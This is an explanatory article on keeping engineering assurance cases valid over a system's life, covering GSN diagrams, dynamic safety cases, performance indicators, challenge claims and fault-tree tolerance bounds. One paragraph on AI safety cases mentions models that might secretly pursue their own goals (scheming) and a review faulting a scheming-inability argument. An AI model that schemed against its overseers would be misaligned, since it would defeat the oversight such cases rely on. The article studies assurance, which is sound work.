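# Keeping an assurance case valid over time: tolerance bounds on claims and triggers for review

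## What an assurance case is and how it goes out of date

An assurance case is a structured argument, together with the evidence for it, that a system meets a stated requirement in a stated use. When the requirement is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The modern practice grew out of a series of major accidents, including the 1988 explosion and collapse of the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 workers. The accidents led to calls for designers and operators to show in writing that they had thought about safety systematically, as Diemert (2026) recounts in the doctoral dissertation *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*. New defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain now need a safety case before they can be approved, according to *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. Canada's nuclear regulator will not license a facility without one. Commercial aviation is a partial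 exception, since makers of airborne software have mostly relied on very strict development processes instead.

A regulator or a company accepts an assurance case on a particular day. The system then runs for years, sometimes decades, while its parts, surroundings and users' habits change but the document does not. The practical problem is to write the case so that observations from operation can show when it is no longer true, and to decide in advance how large a departure from its claims matters and who must act.

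### A case in five boxes

A common way to lay out the argument is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. An aircraft that taxis by itself makes a convenient example. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe one that follows the painted centreline of the runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. Their figures are illustrative, and they are enough for a small case:

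- Goal G1, a rectangle at the top: "The risk of running off the side of the runway is within the approved level."
- Context C1, a box beside G1: "Taxiing at 25 knots at dusk, on a wet runway, in low visibility, with no crosswind."
- Assumption A1, an oval marked with the letter A, also beside G1: "Something hides the centreline on at most 5 taxi operations in 100."
- Goal G2, a rectangle below G1: "When the position estimate goes wrong, the system stops using it at least 3 times in 4."
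- Solution Sn1, a circle below G2: "Flight test report: 32 tests, 24 successes."

The goals are claims, statements that can be true or false, and G1 is the top claim, which the whole case supports. The solid-headed arrows from G1 to G2 and from G2 to the test report mean "is supported by". Hollow-headed arrows link G1 to its context and its assumption. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proving it, and it applies to everything beneath the goal it is attached to. G2 alone isn't enough to support G1, so a real case would put more goals next to it, one for each of the other safeguards, such as emergency braking. It would probably also have a strategy box, a parallelogram explaining why those goals together are enough.

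The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a group of safety engineers mostly from British industry and universities, states in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) that using the notation does not establish the truth of the argument. But the diagram lets a critic point to a specific part of the argument. Someone who doubts the figure of 5 in 100 can find A1 and see at once which claims rest on it.

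The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by the same engineers, adopts a stricter definition of a claim. A claim must limit both the value of a clearly defined property and the uncertainty about that value, for a given duration and under given conditions. G2 is incomplete by that definition because it has a value (3 in 4) and inherits its conditions from C1, but has no duration. A reader of G2 cannot tell whether the 24 successes remain valid evidence for a month or for the life of the aircraft.

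### What "valid" means

Logicians call an argument valid when true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and sound when its premises are also true. Wagner and Carlan (2024) point out in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that safety arguments are usually inductive, meaning that the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Wagner and Carlan therefore call an argument valid when its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound when its premises are also true.

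When engineers call a case valid, they usually mean that its evidence and assumptions are still true of the system as people now operate it, and still support the claims. This is closer to what logicians call soundness, but judged at a particular date. If the airport lets its paint wear until A1 is false, the case is no longer valid to the person deciding whether the aircraft may taxi tonight. A logician would still call the argument valid, but unsound, because its form hasn't changed and one premise is now false.

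Evidence can remain accurate but give less support to a claim. If a mechanic fits a different camera, the test report is still an accurate record of 32 tests, but those tests were done with the old camera and may not show how the aircraft performs with the new one.

### Five ways a case stops holding

Even if nobody touches the system or the regulations, revision is almost inevitable, Kelly and McDermid argue in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. Their reason is that engineers write the first version before the system has run, so it rests on predictions of how the machine and its operators will behave. The ways a case can fail fall roughly into five kinds, and most of the examples here are theirs:

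- The system changes: an engineer replaces an obsolete component with one that the original tests did not cover.
- The environment changes: bad weather hides the runway centreline more often than the case assumed.
- Practice drifts: train drivers grow so used to a warning buzzer that they cancel it by reflex.
- New knowledge appears: a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air airliner, and a new regulation on inadvertent deployment followed.
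- The evidence was never as good as believed: a component fails in service more often than the safety analysis estimated.

Kelly and McDermid also mention an example that doesn't fit neatly into the list. The owners of Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors wanted to run them beyond the period originally intended. The plant, the site and the staff could all have stayed the same, but the safety argument depended on an assumed lifetime that was about to run out.

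These failures need different kinds of monitoring. A modified component, busier airspace or careless working habits make the real system differ from the one described in the assurance case, so an inspector who compares the two has a fair chance of noticing. New knowledge and weak evidence create no such difference, so only operating results or an accident involving someone else's system will reveal them.

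Changes in operators' habits are the hardest to notice because each one looks harmless and often makes the system work better. Denney and Pai call the result practical drift, in which real operation gradually departs from the approved baseline and safety margins shrink without an accident to reveal the change. In their taxiing example, operators who want to get more aircraft through the runway let the system use a doubtful position estimate for longer before it disengages. This raises the calculated probability of running off the side from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi operations. The increase is 50%, but the risk stays in the same category on the coarse risk matrix that aviation authorities use. When the operators also tolerate a larger deviation from the centreline and emergency braking cuts in later, the probability rises to about 2.4 in 10,000, which is about fifteen times the baseline and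 above the approved target.

At that rate, there would still be about a four-in-five chance of completing a thousand taxi operations without an excursion. The operators would then have a clean record and, as they saw it, a faster airport. Denney and Pai stress that nobody is trying to subvert safety. They compare the operators' behavior to keeping up with surrounding traffic that is over the speed limit.

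They also distinguish practical drift, which comes from changes inside the system's boundary, from drift in the operating environment, which happens outside it. The two need different remedies. An operator can tighten a relaxed safeguard again, but can't control the fog and may have to restrict when the aircraft taxis.

Written procedures also change as people use them. Habli's lecture slides, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, show pages from the Boeing 757 quick reference handbook, then the same pages with pilots' own annotations. A safety case that cites the handbook cites the version without those annotations.

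### Why approval day hides the problem

The pioneers of the safety case meant it to last through a system's life, but Diemert describes how companies have largely treated it as a one-off document, which the team prepares at the end of a project to support the decision to deploy and may not maintain afterwards. Approval is a yes-or-no decision, so once it is granted, people have little incentive to check whether the case's assumptions still hold.

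Kelly and McDermid, who drew partly on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, found that existing cases often left assumptions implicit and treated context as common knowledge. Finding out what a change affected then took a lot of investigation. In the train buzzer example, the argument depended on drivers heeding the alarm, but perhaps no one had written that down, and so no one had the task of checking it.

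Confirmation bias makes this worse, because a team that sets out to show that its system is safe will tend to accept evidence that agrees. Hawkins, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists this bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with assurance done after the fact and safety cases treated as a paperwork exercise. The standard cautionary example is the 2006 crash of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry report, which Habli quotes, criticised "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety". An out-of-date case can be worse than none because, as Wagner and Carlan note, an argument that no longer matches the system gives a false sense of safety.

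Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a talk to a group concerned with software certification, summarise the traditional position before departing from it. On that view, engineers establish confidence at design time and should rarely have to update the argument, because an argument that needs changing after operation begins was invalid in the first place. This position has merit because it encourages designers to allow for the worst credible conditions at the outset, so they meet fewer surprises later. It also limits the risk that a team free to rewrite its argument whenever new data contradict it will simply fit the argument to whatever the system does.

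In Denney and Pai's framework, the assurance case is still made for a design that accounts for the worst credible effects. When operators relax a safeguard, the metric must still count failures against the original requirement, even though the safeguard now works to a looser one.

But "invalid in the first place" describes only some of the failures. It fits weak evidence, and arguably a hazard that nobody had thought of, since the original argument relied on a complete list of hazards. It doesn't fit worn paint or a replaced camera, where the case was true when it was written and became false later. Even where the diagnosis is right, it doesn't help the person who has to discover the flaw from operating data. Rare revisions are a reasonable goal for a machine with a fixed design and a narrow use, but they seem unrealistic for an autonomous car on public roads.

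### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed tying the argument to monitoring, so that operational data would prompt changes to the case. Habli's slides, based on that paper, set out four principles. First, safety is a matter of continuing operation as well as design. Second, the owners of a case should look for precursors of hazardous behaviour rather than wait for faults and failures. Third, they should be able to compute their current confidence from operational data, which probably requires a lot of automation. Fourth, the argument should be well formed but open to updating, with unfinished parts and open tasks, because the system is still evolving.

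The work is a repeating cycle that starts with identifying where the case is uncertain. Denney, Pai and Habli call such a gap an assurance deficit, and they link each one to variables that someone can observe. In the taxiing case, one deficit is the doubt about how often the centreline is hidden, and the variable is the share of operations on which that happens. The operators monitor the variable, check whether it has passed its threshold, and revise their confidence in the claims that depend on it. They then respond by changing the aircraft, the conditions of use, the argument or a combination of these. Their response depends on how far confidence has fallen, how urgent the matter is, and which options they had planned in advance.

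Habli gives two sample rules for the last step. In the first, if traffic density rises above an assumed limit, software removes the branch of the argument that depended on that limit. In the second, if confidence in a particular claim drops below a set level, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence for that claim. The second rule seems more useful, because deleting a branch keeps the diagram accurate but leaves a claim without support, and a person still has to decide whether the aircraft should keep moving.

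Habli notes several hard questions that the proposal left open. One is how a team should choose which deficits to monitor, since any real case has a great many. Another is how to deal with complete surprises. Habli replies that accidents rarely are complete surprises, because the information usually exists but is hard to find or analyse, or has low priority. An organisation can benefit from that information only if it is prepared to look for it.

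Denney and Pai later also pointed out that monitoring of this kind, including in their own earlier work, suggests which part of an argument has failed but leaves implicit how much the risk has changed. Related ideas have since been adopted in some practice, notably in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that calls for performance indicators on the claims of a case. Still, a decade after the 2015 paper, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) found that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce".

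For the taxiing aircraft, the claim to monitor would be G2, that the system drops a bad position estimate at least three times in four. An indicator, which is a metric with a threshold and a stated amount of operation, counts how often the system fails to do this over a set number of taxi operations. A tolerance bound sets how high the failure rate may go before the claim above it fails. Someone then has to decide, usually from a handful of events, whether the true rate has crossed that bound or the failures were due to chance. Confidence in G2, and so in G1, is revised to reflect that decision. If confidence falls far enough, or a date agreed beforehand arrives, the owner of the case must review it and repair any faults found in the argument, the aircraft or the rules for operating it.

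## Writing claims that observations can contradict

Goal G2 for the taxiing aircraft includes a number, which is unusual. Safety arguments often contain goals like "the object detector is reliable", which no operating record could contradict because nobody has said how many failures would make a detector unreliable. Someone has to rewrite such a claim before it can be monitored.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a self-driving car whose software must detect pedestrians. A claim about its camera-based detector might go through these drafts (the figures are invented):

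1. "The detector is reliable."
2. "The detector rarely misses a pedestrian."
3. "The detector misses at most 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles."
4. "On mapped city streets, by day or under street lighting, the detector misses at most 2 pedestrians within 40 metres per 1,000 miles."
5. The same, with "measured across the fleet over each 100,000 miles, from logs in which the radar or the lidar (a laser scanner) registered a person and the camera software did not."

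The second draft adds a quantity, the third a limit, the fourth the operating conditions, and the fifth the exposure and the data source. Each addition removes a way to explain away contrary observations. Without the 40 metres, for instance, a team that wants to keep its claim can decide afterwards that the missed pedestrians were too far away to matter. Because of its operating conditions, though, the fourth draft doesn't cover snow or unlit country lanes, so the case now needs another claim, that the car doesn't drive in either. The figure of 2 depends on how much risk the claims above it allow.

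The data source is probably the hardest part to write, because a car that misses a pedestrian doesn't log the miss. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, use a similar example of a pedestrian on a crosswalk and point out that nobody can directly measure the probability of a missed detection while the vehicle is driving. Comparing sensors solves part of the problem. A car with three kinds of sensor can count how often two of them agree against the third, but that count leaves out any person whom all three miss.

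Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, avoid the difficulty by working in a simulator. The claim about their construction-cone detector rests on a test in which it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. During simulated driving, a monitor divides the number of cones missed in each frame by the number present within a set distance, and records a violation if the fraction exceeds a threshold. The simulator stores the position of every cone. On a real motorway nobody has that information, and an operator would have to pay people to label a sample of the recordings. It therefore makes sense to decide where the data will come from before debating the threshold.

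### The UL 4600 definition

In UL 4600, a safety performance indicator (SPI) is a metric, supported by evidence, that is compared with a threshold to "condition a claim in a safety case". Philip Koopman, who wrote much of the standard, has explained this wording, and *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) builds on his explanations. "Evidence" means that the value is measured, so a failure rate that an engineer has only calculated doesn't count. The threshold is needed because a number means little by itself. If one camera misses 1% of pedestrians, that may be fine in a car with two other kinds of sensor but alarming in a car without them. To "condition a claim" means that the comparison is either true or false, and if it is false, the claim is false too.

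Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false even when its indicator looks fine, because an indicator catches only some of the ways the claim can fail. If every sensor misses a pedestrian, for example, the indicator doesn't catch the failure.

A metric that has no threshold, or no claim attached to it, is only a key performance indicator (KPI). How smoothly the car corners is a KPI because no safety claim depends on it, although passengers care about it and it may correlate with crashes. A count of emergency stops on a manager's dashboard is also a KPI until somebody writes down how many would be too many and which claim that would refute. Diemert similarly criticizes dashboards that display many metrics without explaining why they or their thresholds matter.

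A single bad event also does not necessarily violate a claim. If the case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, the first such incident may be within that limit, and people have to check the whole fleet's record to find out. The UL 4600 wording leaves this implicit. Diemert notes that Denney and Pai make exposure a separate part of an indicator, which a rate seems to need. Diemert also loosens the true-or-false rule by allowing several grades. For example, a near-miss score that gives extra weight to pedestrians and cyclists is OK if it is zero over 30 days, a warning if it is above zero and up to 9, and a danger if it is above 9.

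Indicators also differ in when they change. A lagging indicator, such as the number of collisions, changes only after the harm, while a leading indicator changes beforehand, when there is still time to act. Suppose a car has two redundant computers, and the safety case assumes that each fails about once a year. If one of them actually crashes every ten minutes, nobody in the car will notice because the other takes over, but both will fail together much sooner than the case predicts. Counting each computer's failures would reveal the problem on the first day.

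Under UL 4600, lagging indicators alone are not enough. According to Ratiu and colleagues, the standard also highly recommends comparing predictions from leading metrics with later results from lagging ones, and recalibrating the leading metrics to match. The comparison is important because leading indicators are chosen using a theory about what precedes accidents, and that theory may be wrong.

The same event can be classed as either a leading or a lagging indicator. Diemert treats near misses as leading, while Ratiu and colleagues group them with the incidents and losses that lagging indicators should capture. Both classifications make sense, since a near miss comes before a collision but after the failure that caused it. A more useful question is how much time an indicator leaves between the alarm and the loss, and whether the operator could act in that time.

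### Working backwards from failure

A team still has to choose which indicators to monitor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy object that engineers often monitor whatever data are available, or rely on judgement alone. They propose going through the safety argument element by element before the system enters service, and asking what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat each one.

They write each answer as a challenge claim, a statement that would undermine the argument if it became true. For the goal that the detector meets its safety requirement, the challenge is that its performance on the road doesn't. They then name the counter-evidence that would support the challenge, in this case measurements of detection in service. Finally they turn the counter-evidence into a monitoring requirement, which sets out what to monitor, how to judge it and what triggers a response. Some of their examples,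 slightly reworded:

| What the argument relies on | What could prove it wrong | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse on the road | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles, across the fleet | 10% above the rate in the test results |
| The test cases cover the operating conditions | Real conditions differ from the predicted ones | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test data |
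| The test platform represents the real vehicle | Someone modifies the vehicle | Changes to sensors, processors and so on | Notice of a modification |
| The software went through a sound development process | A different version is running | Software version | A version that nobody has approved |
| The camera is calibrated | Nobody has calibrated it recently | Time since last calibration | More than 6 months |

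Five of the nine monitors that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list respond to simple events, such as an unapproved software version or a lidar that stops sending data, and involve no statistics. These are probably the easiest to implement, but a team that thinks of indicators only as rates would overlook them.

The detector did comfortably better in testing than its requirement demanded, so it would still meet the requirement if its miss rate rose by the 10% in the first row. But a rise that large suggests that the tests, the design or the environment may not be as the argument describes, and that someone should find out why. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy don't explain how the fleet would count the pedestrians it missed, a number that Schubert and colleagues consider impossible to measure directly, so the row needs a data source before anyone can use it.

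The method's main advantage is that it gives a reason for every monitor, so a reviewer can see which parts of the argument have no monitor and ask why. Its main limit is that it covers only the challenges the team thinks of. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy used a simplified example and left trials by independent engineers to later work, so it isn't known how many real challenges a typical team would miss.

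Schubert and colleagues' partial remedy is to search from both ends, with safety engineers working down from the hazards and specialists in each function working up from the ways their own component can fail. For a camera, these include glare from direct sunlight, dirt or a plastic bag over the lens, and overheating. A safety engineer who starts from "collision with a pedestrian" could easily overlook causes like the plastic bag.

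### Doubts that stay on the record

A challenge claim is a kind of defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of building assurance cases. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) require a finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that its developers have dealt with every doubt they identified and are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Developers can deal with a doubt by refuting it, by changing the argument or the system, or by knowingly accepting it and recording it as a residual doubt. The paper's example of a residual doubt is that a system designed to tolerate two faults could always suffer a third, although experience suggests that tolerating two is enough.

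Bloomfield and Rushby grade residual doubts by the risk they pose. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold of concern by itself, so the developers must eliminate or reduce it. Minor doubts are below the threshold one at a time but could exceed it in numbers, so that 10 might be acceptable and 100 not. Negligible doubts stay below it even when there are many of them. They also derive a bound on the probability that a claim C is false:

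P(C is false) ≤ P(gap in the reasoning) + P(bad evidence) + P(misapplied step)

The third fault is a gap in the reasoning, because the argument covers only the cases with two or fewer. A misapplied step is logically valid but doesn't fit the system in question. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that C is false whenever one of these doubts is justified. Small doubts add up, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the risk from some of them is very hard to estimate, so for now they rely on expert review to confirm that each is well below the threshold.

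A team that accepts a doubt is predicting that it will rarely matter, and monitoring the system in operation can test that prediction. In the two-fault system, someone can count how often two faults occur together. If that happens much more often than expected, a third fault is more likely than the team believed when it accepted the doubt.

Diemert applies this idea to gVent, a low-cost medical ventilator that a group in Vancouver designed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Two of the unresolved doubts in its safety argument depend on indicators: how often the control software runs out of memory, and how often excess voltage makes the computing hardware fail. For both, more than one event per million device-hours is a warning and more than one per 100,000 is a danger. The project ended with a prototype, so Diemert invented field data for 100 ventilators in use half the time and reporting every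 45 days. One memory failure in the first 108,000 hours produces a warning. A second by 162,000 hours raises the rate to 1.2 per 100,000, and belief in the top claim falls below the level the team had set for continued operation.

The exposure needs as much thought as the threshold. With the same figures, the first report covers 54,000 hours, so a single failure would give a rate of about 1.9 per 100,000 hours. The indicator would go straight to danger, skipping the warning grade.

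### Checking the indicators themselves

A team that relies on indicators is making a further claim, that the indicators would reveal a broken case in time. Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, write this out as an argument in its own right. Its top goal is that the indicators keep a given safety case valid throughout the product's life, and it has three branches:

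- **Sufficient indicators.** Lagging indicators capture every loss, incident and near miss at the level of the whole vehicle, leading ones give enough warning, and together they cover the important parts of the case.
- **Sound collection and analysis.** The data arrive reliably, and someone looks for the root cause of every violation soon enough to act on it.
- **Adequate response.** The company revises the case and its indicators, changes the software or restricts the vehicles, which can mean lower speeds, a smaller operating area or grounding the fleet.

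Ratiu and colleagues then challenge their own argument with eleven claims. Some would be close to fatal if true, such as the claim that no set of indicators can be sufficient for a complex system in an open world. Others are more mundane, such as the claims that the case may be too large to cover or that the response may come too late. To find out whether the challenges are true of a particular fleet, they propose eight meta-indicators, which track how well the ordinary indicators are working. One goes off when a loss occurs although no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold, which means the early warnings failed. Another goes off when an indicator is violated again before anyone has finished analysing the previous violation, a sign that the safety team can't keep up. Others flag violations for which nobody can find a cause, and violations that continue after the company has responded.

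The checks for an overloaded team and for missing causes seem the most useful, since they can give a warning before anyone is hurt. The check for unpredicted losses is a lagging indicator, because it triggers only after a loss. The proposal also gives no thresholds, which UL 4600 would require for an ordinary indicator. A large fleet will always produce a few violations that nobody can explain, so someone has to decide how many are too many. Ratiu and colleagues call their work an initial step and have yet to validate the meta-indicators.

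### Vehicles, robots and AI models

Recent projects have tried to derive indicators from real cases and standards. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, do this for a driving function that handles construction zones. They express the uncertainty in the assurance case using Dempster-Shafer theory, which mathematically separates disbelief from ignorance, then look for defeaters and define indicators from them. They argue that indicators on sufficiently detailed sub-claims can warn of a problem before a safety-critical event and supply evidence on uncertainties that were unresolved at deployment.

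Buysse and colleagues examined the standards for collaborative robots, which work next to people. They looked for indicators that engineers could both extract from the safety case and use while the robot is running, for features such as force limits, speed limits and hand-guiding, in which a person leads the arm. A force limit is close to an ideal starting point because it already has a quantity, a unit and a maximum. The claim "detects pedestrians reliably" has none of these, which may be why so much of the effort on vehicles goes into proxies.

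Schubert and colleagues report on the largest of these efforts, a German project with about 40 institutions and four vehicle prototypes. Most of their lessons are about people. It was often unclear who had to supply which information, and the specialists in each function often saw the requests as an extra burden. New members had to learn the prototypes' inherited architecture before they could say where a measurement would come from. The project responded by defining roles, holding workshops and keeping a shared log of each proposed indicator's description, range and unit, preferably with its uncertainty. This work has to happen early because it affects which sensors and software interfaces the vehicle will have. The process deliberately leaves out thresholds, and the team didn't achieve full traceability from each design decision back to its reasons. By the UL 4600 definition, the process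 therefore produces metrics and the means to collect them, which someone still has to turn into safety performance indicators.

Work on AI safety cases is further behind. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers 112 studies, of which at most 10% link claims to operational monitoring and to decisions based on it. Google DeepMind's argument that its models are unable to scheme, or secretly pursue goals of their own, extends to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) object that this boundary is informal and has no measurable criteria. A time limit is better than nothing, but a successor could differ greatly from the tested model within four months, and no observed difference would place it outside the boundary.

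### Claims that nobody can measure

Some claims, including some of the most important, have no natural metric. Most assurance cases have a step that goes through the hazards one by one, which depends on the list being complete. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that nobody can know that it is. They say such a step supports only the claim that we know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe, which is weaker than the claim that it is safe in all circumstances. Other claims depend on the quality of a judgement, for example that the training data represent the roads where the car will drive. Forcing a number onto these claims can make matters worse. For example, the number of hazards on a list is easy to count but has little to do with how many are missing.

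An operator can test the hazard list by counting incidents and near misses whose cause isn't on it. One is enough to refute the claim that the list is complete. A weaker claim, such as that operation reveals at most one new hazard per million miles, would survive a single surprise but fail if they kept occurring. The operator can also track smaller surprises, such as how often a car's perception software classifies an object with low confidence or switches back and forth between two labels for it. A count of zero is weak evidence unless staff find it easy to report oddities and somebody compares the reports with the list.

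Other claims have a proxy, a measurable quantity that should change with the one the claim is about. For missed pedestrians, Schubert and colleagues suggest estimates of the perception model's uncertainty, such as the disagreement among several networks doing the same task. They also include weather, time of day and speed, which affect how well the model performs. For a claim that software is simple, Diemert suggests combining measures such as its length and how tightly its modules depend on one another.

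A proxy can stop tracking the thing it stands for. For example, several networks trained on similar images may agree and all be wrong about a pedestrian in an unusual costume. A case that uses a proxy therefore also needs a claim that the proxy still works, and someone should test that claim regularly against labelled recordings or real incidents.

Even human judgement can be measured to some extent. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a program that checks code automatically and raises alarms, some of them false, which human reviewers must sort through. The consequences of wrongly dismissing an alarm are very hard to predict, so they suggest collecting statistics on how reliably people do the task. A team could do this by planting known bugs and counting how many the reviewers miss. UL 4600 highly recommends metrics for a company's safety culture as well, though a culture score seems much easier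 to game than a count of missed bugs.

Where no proxy is credible, the team can schedule an expert check. Herd and Heinemann treat such checks as one type of indicator. Some of their indicators update continuously, some after an event such as a major software release, and others, such as a judgement of whether the data are still representative, only at long intervals. Between checks, the team can keep the old assessment or gradually give it less weight so that stale evidence doesn't dominate.

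An expert check can contradict a claim only if some result of the check would make the claim false. "A specialist will review the hazard list every year" doesn't meet that condition, because it would still be true if the specialist found the list badly out of date. A better version would be "Each year, engineers who did not write the hazard list will compare it with the current design and all incident reports from the past 12 months, and will find no serious hazard missing."

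## Setting the tolerance: how far a quantity may move

A claim that a detector misses at most 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles needs a reason for choosing 2. The reason normally comes from higher up in the case. A standard or a regulator limits the probability of an accident, and engineers work out how often each part can fail before the total exceeds that limit. That maximum failure rate is the part's tolerance bound. For hardware with known failure rates, engineers can calculate the bound from a fault tree, a diagram the team has often already drawn for its safety analysis.

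### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree starts from the failure that people want to prevent, called the top event, and traces it back to basic events such as a stuck valve. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, dates the method to 1961, when engineers used it on a missile launch control system. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), one risk calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that the agency avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

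Suppose that an emergency cooling system has two pumps and one shared valve (the figures are invented). Cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the valve sticks. Each of these is a minimal cut set, a group of basic events that together cause the top event and would no longer do so if any one of them were missing. If the pumps fail independently, with probabilities q1 and q2, and the valve sticks with probability q3, then

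P(cooling fails) ≈ q1 × q2 + q3

The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts the occasions when both pumps fail and the valve also sticks. For rare events the error is tiny and conservative. With q1 = q2 = 0.005 and q3 = 0.00005, cooling fails on 0.000075 of the occasions when someone needs it. If the limit is 0.0001, the margin is 0.000025.

In larger trees, a few cut sets often contribute most of the failure probability. Jahanian analyses a safety system with seven basic events and seven minimal cut sets. One cut set, the failure of both valves meant to contain the hazard, accounts for about 95% of the system's failure probability, so it makes sense to start with the valves when setting tolerances.

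### Raising one probability at a time

Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat (2015), in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, calculate how far the probability of each basic event can rise before the top event exceeds its limit. They find the cut sets, then raise the probability of one event at a time, holding the others at their original values, and record the highest value that keeps the top event within its limit. They then rank the events by relative margin, which is the permitted increase divided by the current value. The event with the smallest relative margin is the most sensitive.

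The maximum takes one line of algebra. If x is the probability of the chosen event, the sum over the cut sets always has the form a·x + b, so

maximum x = (limit − b) / a

For the valve, a is 1 and b is 0.000025, the probability that both pumps fail. The valve's maximum is 0.000075, an increase of 50%. For a pump, a is 0.005 (the other pump) and b is 0.00005 (the valve), so the maximum is 0.01, an increase of 100%. The valve is more sensitive, although a pump fails a hundred times as often. The factor a is almost the same as the Birnbaum index, a common measure of a component's importance. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) defines the index as the probability of the top event when the component has failed, minus the probability of the top event when it hasn't.

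Jaradat and colleagues try the method on a hypothetical aircraft braking system from an aviation standard. Faults in its control unit must cause a loss of braking commands on fewer than 3.3 flights in 100,000, and the estimated rate is about 0.15 in 100,000. The most sensitive event is a false failure report from the unit that checks the two computer channels, yet its probability could rise to about 40 times its estimated value without breaking the limit. The failure probability of each channel's power supply could apparently rise from 0.0000675 to 0.145.

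That last figure is slightly too high. It omits the cut sets in which a power supply fails while the switch between the channels is stuck, and including them lowers the maximum to about 0.137. Jaradat and Bate, in *Deriving Hierarchical Safety Contracts*, say that one limitation of the original method is that it neglects events that appear twice in a tree. A more serious limitation is that the method allows only one event to change at a time.

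### Margins are shared

In the cooling system, the valve may get 50% worse and a pump may get twice as bad. If both happen, the probability that cooling fails is

0.01 × 0.005 + 0.000075 = 0.000125

which is 25% above the limit. The engineer responsible for the pumps and the engineer responsible for the valve could each truthfully report that their part was within its bound. The trouble is that both bounds spend the same 0.000025.

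Parts often get worse together because they have the same supplier, the same maintenance budget or the same weather. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases*, Jaradat and Bate (2017) suppose that managers replace both power supplies in the braking system with a less reliable model. The system stays within its limit if the new model's failure probability is 0.005, but not if it is 0.006. In the one-at-a-time table, the limit for either power supply was 0.145, about 24 times 0.006.

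A team therefore has to divide the margin. For the cooling system, some of the options are:

| How the margin is divided | Each pump may reach | The valve may reach | Cooling failure if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part gets all of it | 0.01 | 0.000075 | 0.000175 |
| In proportion to what each cut set contributes now | 0.00577 | 0.0000667 | 0.0001 |
| All of it to the pumps | 0.00707 | 0.00005 (no change) | 0.0001 |
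| In proportion, with half kept in reserve | 0.0054 | 0.0000583 | 0.0000875 |

Jaradat and Bate's extended method divides the margin in proportion, working down the tree from the top event. If an event appears in several places, it gets the smallest of the values calculated for it. Each power supply in the braking system may then reach about 0.00032. They also offer a version for predicted changes, which gives the margin only to the parts that engineers expect to change and raises the limit to about 0.0013. Both values are safe but leave margin unused, since the two power supplies could reach about 0.0054 together if nothing else changed. This is mostly because a proportional rule gives most of the margin to the branches that contribute most now, and the power supplies contribute little.

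A team can avoid the waste by leaving the margin undivided and, whenever one estimate changes, recalculating the top event from the current estimates for every part in the tree. This permits any safe combination of estimates. But whoever does the calculation needs all the figures, whereas a pump supplier with a separate bound needs to know only about the pump. Separate bounds therefore seem better across companies, and the full calculation seems better within one team.

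Whichever rule the team chooses, it must recalculate the bounds after each change. In one of Jaradat and Bate's scenarios, the new power supplies have a failure probability of 0.0003, which is within their bounds, and the analysts then redistribute the remaining margin. Without this step, several small changes could each use the same margin, and each would look acceptable to the person who approved it.

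### Safety contracts

A bound in a spreadsheet is easy to lose, and so are the conditions that made it correct. Jaradat and colleagues store both in a safety contract, which guarantees a property as long as certain assumptions hold. The idea comes from software design, where a programmer might guarantee that a task finishes within 10 milliseconds if it is compiled with a particular compiler, runs on a particular processor with the caches off, and is not interrupted.

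A contract for the cooling system, using the proportional bounds, could be:

- Guarantee: cooling fails on at most 0.0001 of demands.
- Assumption 1: each pump fails on at most 0.00577 of demands.
- Assumption 2: the valve sticks on at most 0.0000667 of demands.
- Assumption 3: the pumps and the valve fail independently.
- Assumption 4: the logic of the fault tree hasn't changed.
- Link: the goal in the safety argument that depends on the guarantee.

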